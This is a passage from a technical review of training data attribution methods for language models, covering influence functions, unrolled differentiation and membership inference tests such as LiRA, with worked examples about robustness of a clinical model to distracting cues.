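Projection did not reduce accuracy on the small model, but it did on the larger one, where all three methods did worse. MAGIC, a method that differentiates through every step of the training run instead of relying on the curvature at the end, reached 0.83 on GPT-2 in 21 minutes. It ran out of GPU memory on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

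Quirke and colleagues, also using GPT-2, retrained the model 400 times on different subsets of its fine-tuning data and compared the results with sums of the examples' scores. The correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. EK-FAC's figure differs so much from the one in *dattri-LLM* partly because *dattri-LLM* removed one sequence at a time from a run of only 16 updates, while Quirke and colleagues removed many examples together and assumed that their effects add up.

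## Theory and repeated runs: why the estimate can differ from the result of retraining

Language models don't meet the assumptions behind the influence formula, so influence scores can differ from the leave-one-out effect (the change from retraining without one example) even when they are computed exactly. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how serious this is, and some argue that the leave-one-out effect is the wrong thing to predict.

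### How language models break the assumptions

The derivation assumes a unique minimum, but large networks have many parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well, and where training ends depends partly on where it starts. This dependence can completely hide the effect of deleting an example on robustness. Suppose the model from the three-example calculation, which predicts a diagnosis as $\theta_1\times\text{sign}+\theta_2\times\text{cue}$, is trained without the ridge penalty on only two examples. Example A has the sign, the cue and the diagnosis, and example C has only the cue. Training ends at (1, 0), so the model ignores the cue. If a developer deletes C and retrains from (0, 0), training ends at (0.5, 0.5), and the model relies on the cue as much as on the sign. But if the developer deletes C and continues from (1, 0), the parameters don't change, because the model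 already fits A perfectly.

C's influence score is zero because the model also fits C perfectly, which makes C's gradient zero. That score is correct for continuing training without C, but it misses the whole effect that C had on the model trained from scratch. The leverage correction does not help, because C's leverage is 1 and the correction would divide zero by zero. The assumption of a small change also fails, because training eventually reaches (1, 0) with any positive weight on C and ends elsewhere only if C is removed completely. Examples that a language model has learned thoroughly also have small gradients, so their scores could understate their effect on it.

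Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting. If an example is then removed and training continues from the finished model, the loss can change both because the example is missing and because the model has trained for longer. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the effect of extra training alone on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. After two more passes through the data with nothing removed, the loss on one test image had fallen by 0.679 and the loss on another had risen by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily exceed the effect of removing one photograph.

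The formula also needs an invertible Hessian, and there is no inverse if the loss is flat in some direction. Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix together ensure that an inverse exists, but directions that are almost flat can still get a very large weight in the score. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, studied this in an image classifier with TRAK scores, where the largest eigenvalue of the relevant matrix was more than 100,000 times the smallest. They asked whether a small change in the training data could reverse the order of two examples in the ranking. With an ordinary measure of distance, they could not rule out a reversal for any pair. When they used a distance adapted to the model's own features, they could guarantee the order of 68.7% of pairs. Both analyses use the same scores but define a small change to the data differently.

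Training is also random, but the derivation assumes that the data alone determine the trained model. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Standard methods gave an image a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

### The early tests on deep networks

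Basu and colleagues checked influence scores by removing single examples and continuing to train. In a small network that classifies iris flowers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and removed each of its 40 most influential training images in turn. The correlation between the estimated effects and the results of retraining was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000, and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet it was below 0.15. The correlation also varied with the test image, from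 0.38 to 0.92 in the same small network. Scores near the 30th percentile of the ranking were much less accurate than scores at the top, where investigators usually look.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier work's different result to its lack of statistical tests. Their larger image networks still gave poor correlations, but they suspected that the retraining procedure was the cause. When they removed an image and resumed training on MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the model had left its old minimum. The "true" effect of removing the image then includes this jump.

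Neither group tested a language model, so the exact correlations are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments raised the question of whether the score or the retraining run is wrong when the two disagree, and that question applies to any network.

### What the damped estimate approximates

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) breaks the difference between influence scores and the results of retraining into five parts.

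| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from scratch, and continuing from the finished parameters |
| Proximity gap | Continuing freely, and continuing with a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters, which is the effect of damping |
| Non-convergence gap | Fitting the training labels further, and preserving the model's current predictions |
| Linearisation error | The exact response to removing the example, and a first-order approximation of it |
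| Solver error | The exact inverse-Hessian product, and the approximation that the software computes |

They measured each part by how far it moved the outputs of models for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language. In logistic regression all five parts were small. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the difference. The non-convergence gap was largest in the study's only language model, a two-layer transformer. The two kinds of error were much smaller, so a better approximation of the inverse Hessian would have brought the scores only slightly closer to the results of retraining.

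The size of the warm-start gap conflicts with a finding by Basu and colleagues. They compared retraining from scratch with continued training and found that both gave similar parameters and correlations, so they used continued training because it was quicker.

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that leaves out all three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the finished parameters, whether or not training had converged. The PBRF is the solution of

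$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

with $\varepsilon=-1/n$ for removal. The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were, and the middle term raises the loss on the example $z$. The first term uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs $y_i$ on training example $i$ have moved from their old values $y_i^s$:

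$$D_i=L_i(y_i)-L_i(y_i^s)-\nabla L_i(y_i^s)^{\top}(y_i-y_i^s)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss as a function of the outputs. For a language model, minimising this term amounts to training on the old model's predicted probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. The finished parameters are therefore optimal at $\varepsilon=0$, even if training stopped early. To first order, the parameters move with $\varepsilon$ at the rate $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s)$, which is the damped formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula as an exact influence on the minimiser of this objective rather than on the retrained model.

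Leave-one-out describes a model that never saw the example, whereas the damped estimate describes the finished model after it has been adjusted slightly to do worse on the example, with its other predictions and its parameters kept nearly the same. In the clinical case, the damped estimate predicts how much easier the model would be to distract if it partly unlearned one case history but predicted the rest of its training text as before.

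Bae and colleagues tested how well influence scores match each alternative for networks trained on MNIST, by removing 20 random training images one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
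| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, a correlation of 0.35 could easily be chance, but the contrast between the first column and the last is clear. The scores also match the results of continued training less closely here than in some of Basu and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Basu and colleagues removed the images with the highest scores, whose effects are easier to detect than those of random images.

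Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for their language models. It suits some robustness questions because its penalty on changed predictions works against training examples that disturb the model in general. *Steering by Influence* argues that this is why the curvature correction favours examples with a specific effect. But partly unlearning an example at the end of training is not the same as never having learned from it, since an early example can shape what the model learns from later ones.

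Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data, and that the warm-start gap also grew. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups of examples and judges group estimates against it instead of against retraining. A method that does well on this test approximates the PBRF, but it may not accurately predict how the model's robustness would change if the group were deleted and the model retrained.

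### Following the whole training run

Unrolled differentiation does not need a minimum at all. It treats the training run as one long calculation and differentiates the final parameters with respect to the weight of an example. Let $r_t$ be the effect on the parameters at step $t$ of giving $z$ slightly less weight. Each step of ordinary gradient descent updates this effect as follows:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

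Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the batch size, $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on the batch, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. The last term adds a new push whenever a batch contains $z$. The factor in brackets carries earlier pushes forward, shrinking them in directions where the loss curves steeply and preserving them in flat ones. If the curvature and the gradient stayed constant for long enough, the pushes would add up to a multiple of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$, as the steps of LiSSA do.

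*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that unrolling can account for the learning-rate schedule and an example's position in the run, which influence functions ignore. Its method, SOURCE, avoids following every step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE divides the run into segments and assumes the statistics of the curvature and gradients stay the same within each one.

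MAGIC follows every step of training. According to *MAGIC* (2025), scoring all the training data for one test image takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, if the training algorithm is smooth. MAGIC also fixes every source of randomness, so it predicts how one specific model would have turned out with different data, rather than what a new run would produce.

MAGIC requires a lot of computation when an investigator wants separate scores for many predictions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes reducing this computation by estimating the full table of scores from a limited number of passes. The problem is smaller for robustness, because a measure averaged over thousands of altered questions is a single number and needs only one pass. Checking the loss on the altered and original questions separately would take two passes.

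Methods that approximate the run also have errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with replayed runs that left an example out of a single update. It found that the largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. The table shows rank correlations with the replayed runs before and after correcting the formula.

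| Model and training text | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Fine-tuning is short and usually has a low learning rate, so these methods should work better for robustness that comes from fine-tuning than for robustness from early pretraining. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual errors, so an investigator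 could use them to find the least trustworthy scores.

### One dataset, many possible models

Even a perfect estimate for one run may be wrong for the next, because training on the same data with another seed produces a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the distribution of trained models changes when an example is removed. The leave-one-out effect is then a difference between two distributions. Ways to measure it include the change in mean, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

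These measures can pick out different examples. In a simple regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted it only modestly but made predictions far less certain. A training example could likewise have little effect on a model's average robustness and still determine how much robustness varies between runs. That would matter to a developer who trains a model once and releases it.

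Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard leave-one-out as noisy but not fundamentally flawed. Suppose that removing a case history raises the robustness measure by 0.001 on average, and that the measure has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds. A researcher would need about 800 runs with the case history and 800 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even exactly correct influence scores should therefore have a low correlation with the results of single retraining runs.

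They also prove that influence functions emerge from unrolled differentiation without assuming convexity. If the learning rate falls at a suitable pace and training settles at a local minimum, the unrolled effect approaches the influence formula, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse Hessian. The pseudoinverse leaves out flat directions. The unrolled effect may have a further component in those directions, which depends on the history of the run and which influence functions cannot capture. The proof requires that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions and that training converges quickly enough. If training ends instead at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the unrolled effect grows without limit.

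In their test on a dataset about concrete strength, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The part that influence functions miss was tiny in this test, but it might be larger for robustness, because training data can leave a model's response to unusual inputs, such as a parrot in a case history, largely undetermined. Developers also stop training language models long before the theorem's conditions apply, so the proof explains why the formula can work without convexity but does not guarantee that it works for a particular model.

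Panda and colleagues' *f-INE* starts from the same randomness but defines influence as a hypothesis test. A set of examples is influential if a quantity such as the test loss makes it easy to tell whether a model was trained with the set. Two examples can have the same average effect but affect individual runs differently. Removing one might raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. A developer who trains once would notice the first effect far more reliably, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from the second.

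The test has two error rates: $\alpha$, for concluding that the set was absent when it was present, and $\beta$, for the reverse. Training consists of many small steps, and by an argument like the central limit theorem, Panda and colleagues reduce the whole trade-off between the errors to one number:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If both error rates are 50%, $\mu$ is 0 and the set has no detectable influence. If both are 16%, $\mu$ is about 2. Its sign shows the direction of the effect.

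Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs. *f-INE* instead takes repeated measurements during one run, comparing the test gradient with random batches with and without the set. It also trains an auxiliary model and subtracts its signal to reduce the correlation between measurements. In their largest test, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20% of *f-INE*'s ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarity over the run, and an expected 20% for a random ranking.

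The *f-INE* scores also varied 64% less across three seeds, relative to their average size. Some of that advantage may come from how the scores are calculated. An *f-INE* score is the largest value of $\mu$ over all decision thresholds, which tends to keep it away from zero. With a similarity score, an average close to zero makes the relative variation look very large.

### Agreement between methods and between model sizes

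An investigator might trust a result without retraining if several methods ranked the same examples highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including mathematics and code, and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

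The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Even gradient similarity and influence functions with a Hessian produced very different overall rankings, although a simple classifier could use the scores from one to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. This does not necessarily mean that the two methods agree. The researchers fitted the classifier separately for each test example and it could learn a negative weight, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable.

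Mostly the same kinds of method resembled each other across models and datasets, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from one unusual model. The choice of method could therefore determine which case histories appear to explain a model's robustness. But the study did not include retraining models without the top-ranked documents, so it cannot show which ranking is more accurate.

Small models take much less compute to analyse and retrain, so it matters whether their results agree with those of larger models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same range of data mixtures. The small models used 175 times less compute. Changes in the mixture generally affected the losses of both sizes similarly, but the strength of the correlation depended on the test data and the size of the small model.

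This supports using small models to choose between data sources, but it does not show that the same individual documents would rank highly in both small and large models. Small models pose a further problem for studying robustness, because one that cannot answer a clinical question even without the distraction has no robustness to trace.

### Is leave-one-out the right target?

Basu and colleagues were the first to argue that influence scores are a poor guide to changing the training data if they barely correlate with the results of retraining, however precisely they match some other quantity. People use the scores to decide what to change, and a developer who deletes the most harmful examples wants the retrained model to improve.

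Bae and colleagues reply that retraining is a flawed standard, because part of the change it measures comes from extra training or a different starting point. They also argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on exact retraining. On this view, influence functions accurately describe how sensitive the finished model is to each example.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues are closer to Basu about the goal and to Bae about the evidence. They keep retraining as the target, provided that researchers average over enough runs, and they interpret low correlations between single runs as mostly noise. But noise cannot be the whole explanation. In the two-example model above, repeating the training many times would show that removing C makes the model depend on the cue, but C's influence score would still be zero.

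In robustness work, the right quantity to estimate depends on the decision it will inform. An investigator who wants to know which examples a particular model's behaviour is most sensitive to can reasonably use the damped estimate or MAGIC. A developer who wants to make the next model harder to distract needs to know what happens after retraining, and close agreement with the PBRF does not show that an estimate predicts this. For large models, Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples, because a group's effect is easier to distinguish from noise. However, Bae and colleagues found that the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate for large groups.

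## Theory: what membership inference tests and how it relates to influence

Computing influence functions requires the training data, which the developers of the most robust models keep private. An outsider who suspects that a particular case history helped to make such a model robust can still use membership inference to test whether the model trained on it, by checking the model's output for a trace of the example. This trace is a leave-one-out effect of the example on the model's loss on that same example, so it reveals little about how the example affects the model's answers to other questions.

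### From a loss threshold to LiRA

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples. The simplest membership inference test, which goes back to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), therefore flags every example whose loss is below a threshold as a member of the training data. Its true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces both rates. The AUC summarises the test's performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member.

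Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) show in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that a test's average accuracy can be misleading. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs, then used the loss threshold to separate those from 25,000 others. The threshold classified about 60% of the photographs correctly. But among the 1% with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were members, because many non-members are easy to classify and so also have a low loss. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the test was much better at ruling out membership than confirming it.

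The same problem would arise with case histories. A model may have a low loss on a routine case of iron deficiency that it was never trained on, and a fairly high loss on a case with a puzzling remark about a parrot even after training on it.

*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) corrects for an example's difficulty with reference models trained on similar data without that example. The calibrated score is the average loss of the reference models minus the loss of the target model, so an easy non-member scores close to zero. On one set of photographs, calibration raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.73, usually with a single reference model. On another, where the uncalibrated test already reached 0.91, calibration made almost no difference.

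Subtracting an average still ignores how much the loss varies between training runs. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, takes this into account as well:

1. Train many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them include the example.
2. Record each model's log-odds $\phi$ for the right answer. These are close to normally distributed, which the loss is not.
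3. Fit one normal distribution to the models trained with the example and another to the models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's log-odds and divide their probability density under the first distribution by their density under the second:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds for a case history average 2 in models trained with it and 1 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the target model's log-odds are 1.8, this result is about 3.3 times as likely for a member as for a non-member.

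This full version, called online LiRA, needs new reference models to test an example that the existing ones did not cover. An offline version uses only models trained without the example and computes the chance that a non-member would score at least as high. In the invented case, that chance is about 5%.

Carlini and colleagues added LiRA's parts one at a time and measured the share of members it identified on the photographs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The plain loss threshold identified almost none. A separate threshold for each example identified 1.7%, adding the log-odds and normal distributions raised this to 5.6%, and also querying the model with shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph raised it to 8.4%. This result required training 256 reference models. On a text dataset, the same method identified only 1.4% of members. LiRA is still the main benchmark for tests that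 use reference models, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

### Why the base rate matters

The probability that a candidate is a member depends on both the likelihood ratio and the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are members. A likelihood ratio of 3.3 makes membership 77% likely if half the candidates are members, but about 3% likely if one in a hundred is.

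The same applies to a test with a fixed threshold. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are members. If $\pi$ is the base rate, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The next table applies an illustrative test, one that catches 5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, to 10,000 candidates.

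| Base rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 250 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 83% |
| One in a hundred | 5 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 5% |

The test is equally good in both rows, but in the second row nearly all the flagged examples are false alarms. Someone who checks a large public collection of case histories against a secret training set may well get results like those in the second row.

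Researchers mostly evaluate membership inference tests on equal numbers of members and non-members. In principle, readers can convert the published rates to precision at any base rate, but *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that most papers plot their results in a way that hides the strictest thresholds, the only ones where precision could be high.

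Even LiRA loses precision under realistic conditions. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with standard measures against overfitting. They chose the threshold from reference models alone, because a real tester cannot tune it on the target's own members. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. When the classifier started from a pretrained model, precision with 10% members fell to 71%. Fine-tuned language models also start from a pretrained model, so their fine-tuning examples may be similarly hard to identify.

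Jebreel and colleagues also found that repeated runs with the strictest thresholds flagged very different sets of examples, so a single flagged case history is weak evidence. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable.

### Membership as a causal effect

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) defines memorization as the causal effect of including an example in the training data. Inclusion is the treatment, and the membership score is the outcome. Each example has two potential scores, $Y(1)$ if the model trains on it and $Y(0)$ if it does not. A single model gives only one of the two, so the paper estimates the average effect over a population, $\mathbb E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$, and compares three ways of doing so.

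In a multi-run design, the researcher picks an example, decides by coin toss whether to include it, trains a model and records the score, then repeats the procedure with a new model. This is a randomized trial, and the average difference in score between included and excluded examples estimates the causal effect without bias. However, the design takes hundreds or thousands of training runs.

In a one-run design, a coin toss decides whether each of many examples is included in the training data, and only one model is trained. Inclusion is still random, but the examples interfere with each other because including one changes the model that scores all the others. If 1,000 similar case histories contain a harmless aside and 500 of them go into the training data, the model may learn to predict the other 500 almost as well. Comparing the two groups then shows little effect of inclusion, although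 leaving out all 1,000 might have a large effect. If training is stable, meaning that replacing one example hardly changes the loss on others, the one-run estimate approaches the average effect of a single inclusion, as Even and colleagues prove. Regularised convex problems meet this condition, but neural networks do so only under further assumptions.

A zero-run design uses a model someone else has already trained. The researcher compares texts that were almost certainly in the training data, such as old Wikipedia articles, with texts written after training ended. The main weakness of this observational design is confounding. Old and new texts differ in topic and style, so the model's loss can differ between them even if it memorized nothing.

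Even and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fine-tuning a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The loss-based test distinguished these titles from those of the second Trump administration with an AUC above 0.95, but from held-out Biden titles with an AUC of only about 0.6. Most of the apparent memorization therefore came from the difference between the two administrations' language.

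To correct for this, they train a separate classifier that uses only the text $x$ to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that it belongs to the member group. They then weight each non-member by $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$, so that non-members that resemble members count most. With these weights, the comparison between administrations also gave an AUC of about 0.6. The correction requires overlap between the groups. If every member mentions a discontinued drug and no non-member does, weighting cannot make the groups comparable.

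Robustness studies have the same confound. If a model resists distraction better on an old public benchmark than on newly written questions, it may have trained on the benchmark, or the new distractions may be harder.

### From self-influence to robustness

Influence estimation and membership inference both compare models trained with and without an example. *f-INE* (Panda et al.) takes its hypothesis test from privacy auditing. The test is a membership test when it uses the loss on the training example itself instead of on another input.

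The influence formula covers this case too. With the loss on $z$ as the measure, it predicts that deleting $z$ raises the model's loss on $z$ by

$$\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

This is the example's self-influence, written as the effect of removal. It cannot be negative if the Hessian is positive definite, whereas influence on a robustness measure can have either sign. A membership score therefore cannot show whether an example helps or harms robustness.

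In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) use self-influence to predict which examples LiRA identifies most easily. For linear regression, they show that self-influence is proportional to the squared prediction error times the leverage, so the most exposed examples are both unusual and badly predicted. For deep networks, they apply the formula only to the last layer, which makes scoring all the examples 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 reference models they used for LiRA.

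They then took the 1% of examples most exposed to LiRA and checked what share were in the top 5% by self-influence. The share was 62% for a small image classifier, compared with 54% when ranking by training loss. For a fully fine-tuned text classifier, it was 29%, compared with 28% for the loss. Both self-influence results are well above the 5% expected by chance, but on text the curvature used in self-influence added only one percentage point over the loss.

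The three-example model, which predicts a diagnosis from a real sign and a spurious cue, shows how self-influence can differ from influence on robustness. Its loss is a sum over the examples, so the factor $1/n$ drops out, and self-influence is the squared error times the leverage. Example A's self-influence is $0.25^2\times0.5=0.031$.

| Example | Change in cue dependence if removed (estimate) | Self-influence (estimate) | Rise in its own loss if removed (exact) |
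|---|---|---|---|
| A: sign and cue, diagnosis present | −0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| B: sign only, diagnosis present | +0.047 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| C: cue only, diagnosis absent | +0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

B and C protect the model against the cue equally well, but C has a ninth of B's self-influence. A makes the model less robust and has about five times C's self-influence. A membership test would detect B most easily, then A, and might miss C. The exact effects of retraining are larger than the estimates but fall in the same order.

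C has little self-influence because the model already predicts it well, with an error of only 0.125. Its gradient is small but points entirely in the direction that changes cue dependence. B's gradient is three times as long and points along the weight on the real sign, so it affects cue dependence only indirectly.

Self-influence does limit how much a single example can affect anything else. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

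$$|\mathcal I_f(z)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla f}\;\sqrt{\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)}$$

The first factor is the same for every training example, and the second is the square root of the example's self-influence, leaving out $1/n$. In the three-example model the limits are 0.108 for A, 0.141 for B and 0.047 for C, so C has as much effect on cue dependence as its self-influence allows.

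Because of the square root, the limit on an example's effect falls more slowly than its self-influence. An example with a hundredth of another's self-influence can still have a tenth of the other's maximum effect, so 100 such examples could together have ten times the other's maximum effect. If robustness comes from many ordinary examples like these, membership tests may detect none of them.

LiRA also has an advantage over the self-influence formula because it retrains. The two-example model without a penalty fits C perfectly, so C's estimated self-influence is zero. But reference models trained from scratch without C predict 0.5 on it instead of 0, and LiRA could detect that difference.

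### Counterfactual memorization

Researchers can measure both kinds of effect directly with the same set of trained models. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines memorization of a training example as the probability that an image classifier labels the example correctly after training on it, minus that probability after training without it. The paper defines the training example's influence on a test example in the same way, using the probability of labelling the test example correctly, so memorization is self-influence measured by retraining.

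Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, instead of training separate models for every example. For any training example, some of the models were trained on it and the rest were not. Comparing the two groups gives the example's average effect on predictions for itself and for every test example, without having to compute influence from gradients or a Hessian.

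They used this method to test Feldman's theory that memorization helps a model generalize when the data contain many rare types. For example, a model may need to memorize the one training picture of an unusual bee to recognize another like it. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image clearly improved accuracy on a test image of the same class. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%, but overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%.

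Memorization can therefore matter for a model's answers to rare questions. But Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs only among memorized examples, so their results cannot show how much influence other examples have. The strongest pairs were also nearly always close copies or photographs from the same series. If a model learned from a case history to ignore irrelevant remarks in general, that case history would have to affect its answers to questions that look nothing like it.

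Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended the definitions to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They trained 400 language models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, and measured how accurately the models predicted the next token. An old press report in capital letters had a memorization score of 0.65. A templated report on stock options scored 0.04, because removing one report leaves many similar ones in the data.

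Documents with low memorization had little influence on any validation text, as the inequality would suggest. But high memorization did not guarantee influence, and many of the most memorized documents were badly formatted or unusual text. Most validation texts received almost no influence from any single document. The strongest effects came from near-identical news stories, and weaker ones from different reports of the same event. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models might show strong influence between texts that share meaning but not wording, the kind of influence that would matter most for robustness to rewording.

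Near-copies can also make a text's self-influence understate how well a model has learned it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 versions of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on subsets of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Records with four altered copies had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, but the model's reproductions of their answers scored about five times as high on a standard measure of word overlap. The largest influence of any training record on a unique record was on average nine times the second largest, compared with only 1.3 times for a record with copies.

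If a behaviour depends on a group of similar records, each record can have low self-influence even though the group matters a great deal. A membership test may also flag a case history that was never in the training data if the target model trained on a close copy and the reference models did not.

### What a membership test can add

When the training data are secret, membership tests can help an investigator narrow down the candidates by ruling out examples that the model never saw, even as copies. But a negative result from a typical test is only weak evidence that an example was absent from the training data. The illustrative test above misses 95% of members, so if half the candidates are members, an example it does not flag still has a 49% chance of being one. A very high loss is better evidence of absence, at least in models that fit their training data closely. A positive result makes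 an example worth investigating, but determining whether it affected robustness requires influence estimates or retraining.

Applying membership tests to the evaluation questions can also help to distinguish recall from generalization. Suppose a clinical model gives the right answer despite the remark about the parrot. If the question, the remark and the answer were all in its training data, the model may have memorized the answer and might fail on a question with a new distraction. A benchmark of altered questions measures robustness only if the model has not trained on them.

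Reinforcement learning can defeat a membership test based on loss. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, the model trains on its own solutions, so training need not make the published solution more probable. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) finds that training on questions in this way can change a model's behaviour on them without making the training easier to detect with tests based on probability. A model could therefore answer a distracting question correctly because it trained on that question, even if the loss shows no sign of membership.

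## Controlled experiments: how well membership inference works on language models

Membership inference is harder on a large language model than on a small classifier, because the model usually processes each pretraining text only once or a few times, among millions or billions of others. In experiments where researchers know the training data exactly, even the strongest test of a single pretraining text does only moderately better than guessing. Fine-tuning examples can be much easier to detect, but a near-copy of an example can produce the same test result as the example.

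### Benchmarks that measured the age of a text

In 2023 and 2024, several groups reported AUCs of around 0.8 on released language models. They used zero-run designs, with older texts as members and texts published after training ended as non-members. WikiMIA, one such benchmark, contains passages from Wikipedia articles about events before and after early 2023.

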